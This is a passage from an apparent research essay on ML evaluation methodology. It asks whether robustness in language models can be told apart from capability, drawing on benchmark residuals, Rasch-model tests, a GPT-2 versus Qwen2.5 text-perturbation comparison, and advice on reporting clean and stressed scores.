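If two models have the same clean score but clearly different stressed scores, measured ability does not determine robustness. The gpt-oss pair is good evidence of this because each BoolQ accuracy figure comes from 2,400 answers. Hunyuan-3 and Qwen3.8-Max have the same clean score on APEX-Agents, but they are a weaker match because each of those scores comes from only 25 runs. If the errors in the two clean scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 14 points, close to the 17.7-point gap between the models' stressed scores.

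An intervention can provide stronger evidence if it changes one score but not the other. For example, retrying failed calls let Mazumder's weakest agent recover from every timeout, and should make no difference when every call works. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted tests. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that having a model paraphrase a reworded question before answering can narrow the gap between what it sometimes gets right and what it reliably gets right.

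How to interpret the retries depends on what counts as the model. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* proposes treating the surrounding software as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same across evaluations. The retries are then part of the agent's capability if every test includes them, but a separate condition if the evaluator switches them on and off. The experiment therefore shows that a system can become more robust while its language model stays the same, but it doesn't show that language models have a robustness trait of their own.

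### Residuals that recur and predict

If robustness is a general trait, a model that beats its baseline on one benchmark should tend to do so on another. A new calculation for the ten agents of Xu and colleagues gives a rank correlation of about −0.3 between the residuals on APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

Noise would weaken such a correlation even if the trait were real:

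expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set of residuals × reliability of the other).

If half the variance in each set of residuals is noise, even a perfectly shared trait would produce a correlation of only 0.5 between benchmarks. An evaluator should first check that the residuals are consistent within each benchmark, for example by calculating them separately on two halves of the tasks. If they aren't, a low correlation between benchmarks is weak evidence against a shared trait.

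A useful residual should also help to predict failures that the evaluator has not yet seen. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes an experiment on 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned from different random starting points to judge the sentiment of reviews. The versions had similar accuracy on familiar reviews, but eight tests of specific skills helped to predict which would do well on text from new domains. To check such a prediction convincingly, an evaluator would fit it to some models and test it on others, because nine irrelevant predictors would explain about 9% of the variance among 100 models by chance.

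Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, provide a method for testing this on individual answers. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, the method has four steps:

1. Combine the models' right and wrong answers on the two benchmarks and hide 20% of them.
2. Fit a Rasch model to the rest, giving each language model one ability for both benchmarks.
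3. Fit the benchmarks separately, giving each language model two abilities.
4. Compare how well the two approaches predict the hidden answers.

If two abilities predict no better than one, the answers give no reason to treat the benchmarks as measuring different things.

An evaluator could check whether two abilities predict models' results on the clean and stressed versions of a test better than one. Each version of a question would have its own difficulty, so if stress lowered every model's logit of a correct answer by the same amount, that loss would not count as a second ability. Two abilities would predict better only if stress consistently hurt some models more than others across questions.

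Robustness might well fail this test, since even capabilities with different names are hard to tell apart. Social scientists expect tests of one ability to agree with each other (convergent validity) and to agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies these criteria to language models. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on tests of one capability, such as reasoning, often matched rankings on tests of another, such as knowledge, as closely as they matched each other. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same concept. Agreement between two stress tests is therefore weak evidence of a robustness trait if both use the same format or if each agrees just as closely with a capability index.

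### Damaged text in two model families

In September 2026, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared four GPT-2 models with two Qwen2.5 models on 300 damaged passages from Wikipedia. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A lower loss is better. To adjust for clean performance, they calculated

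adjusted difference = (GPT-2's stressed loss − its clean loss) − (Qwen2.5's stressed loss − its clean loss).

GPT-2's loss was 0.592 higher than Qwen2.5's on clean text and 0.438 higher with 5% of tokens replaced at random. Under this noise, GPT-2 looks worse before the adjustment but more robust after it, because its loss rose by 0.154 less than Qwen2.5's. In the table, a negative number means that GPT-2's loss rose less.

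| Damage to the text | 5% damaged | 30% damaged | 50% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | +0.05 | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Typing errors | +0.10 | −0.52 | −0.82 |
| Random tokens | −0.15 | −0.86 | −1.30 |
| Random words | −0.05 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Synonyms | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | +0.11 | +0.30 | +0.26 |

Neither the GPT-2 nor the Qwen2.5 family is more robust to every kind of damage. GPT-2 holds up better when random tokens replace the originals and worse when the tokens are shuffled. For random characters and typing errors, which family is more robust depends on the amount of damage. It can also depend on the measure. With 30% of characters replaced, GPT-2's loss rose less than Qwen2.5's, but the text GPT-2 generated changed slightly more.

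Comparing two individual models gives no clearer answer. With 5% of tokens replaced at random, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B had similar losses of 4.29 and 4.22. At 30%, GPT-2 XL had the lower loss, 8.29 against 8.87. But when Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of tokens with ones chosen to raise the loss as much as possible, GPT-2 XL had the higher loss, 10.34 against 10.09.

Chan and colleagues give no uncertainty for the adjusted differences and do not claim they are statistically significant. The two families also split text into different tokens and draw random replacements from different vocabularies, so replacing 30% of tokens may not be equally stressful for both. The results show that subtracting clean performance is not enough to rank these families by robustness, but they don't prove that capability and robustness are inseparable.

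### What to report when separation fails

When none of these tests can separate capability from robustness, the evaluator should report the unadjusted clean and stressed scores side by side, along with the number of tasks, the uncertainty of each score and the exact stressor. Reporting only a residual or ratio would imply a distinction that the evidence doesn't support.

If a capability includes robustness by definition, the evaluator can also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every wording. If recovering from a fault takes the same skills as the task, a record of how often the agent finished the task after a fault is more informative than an adjusted score. If training may have improved both capability and robustness, the evaluator should report both scores from before and after the training. If the available models are too few or too similar, the evaluator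 should state this in the report and not rank them by residual.

Two unadjusted scores are often enough for a decision. If a share *q* of a company's tasks involves the stressor, an agent's expected score is

(1 − *q*) × clean score + *q* × stressed score.

On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.0% on clean tasks and 47.0% when the tasks contained flawed information, while Claude Opus 5 scored 81.0% and 68.2%. V4-Flash has the higher expected score if fewer than about 25% of tasks contain such flaws; above that, Opus 5 does. A company choosing between them can use this comparison without knowing whether V4-Flash's drop comes from fragility or limited ability, but it has to assume that the 25 test tasks and their flaws resemble its own.
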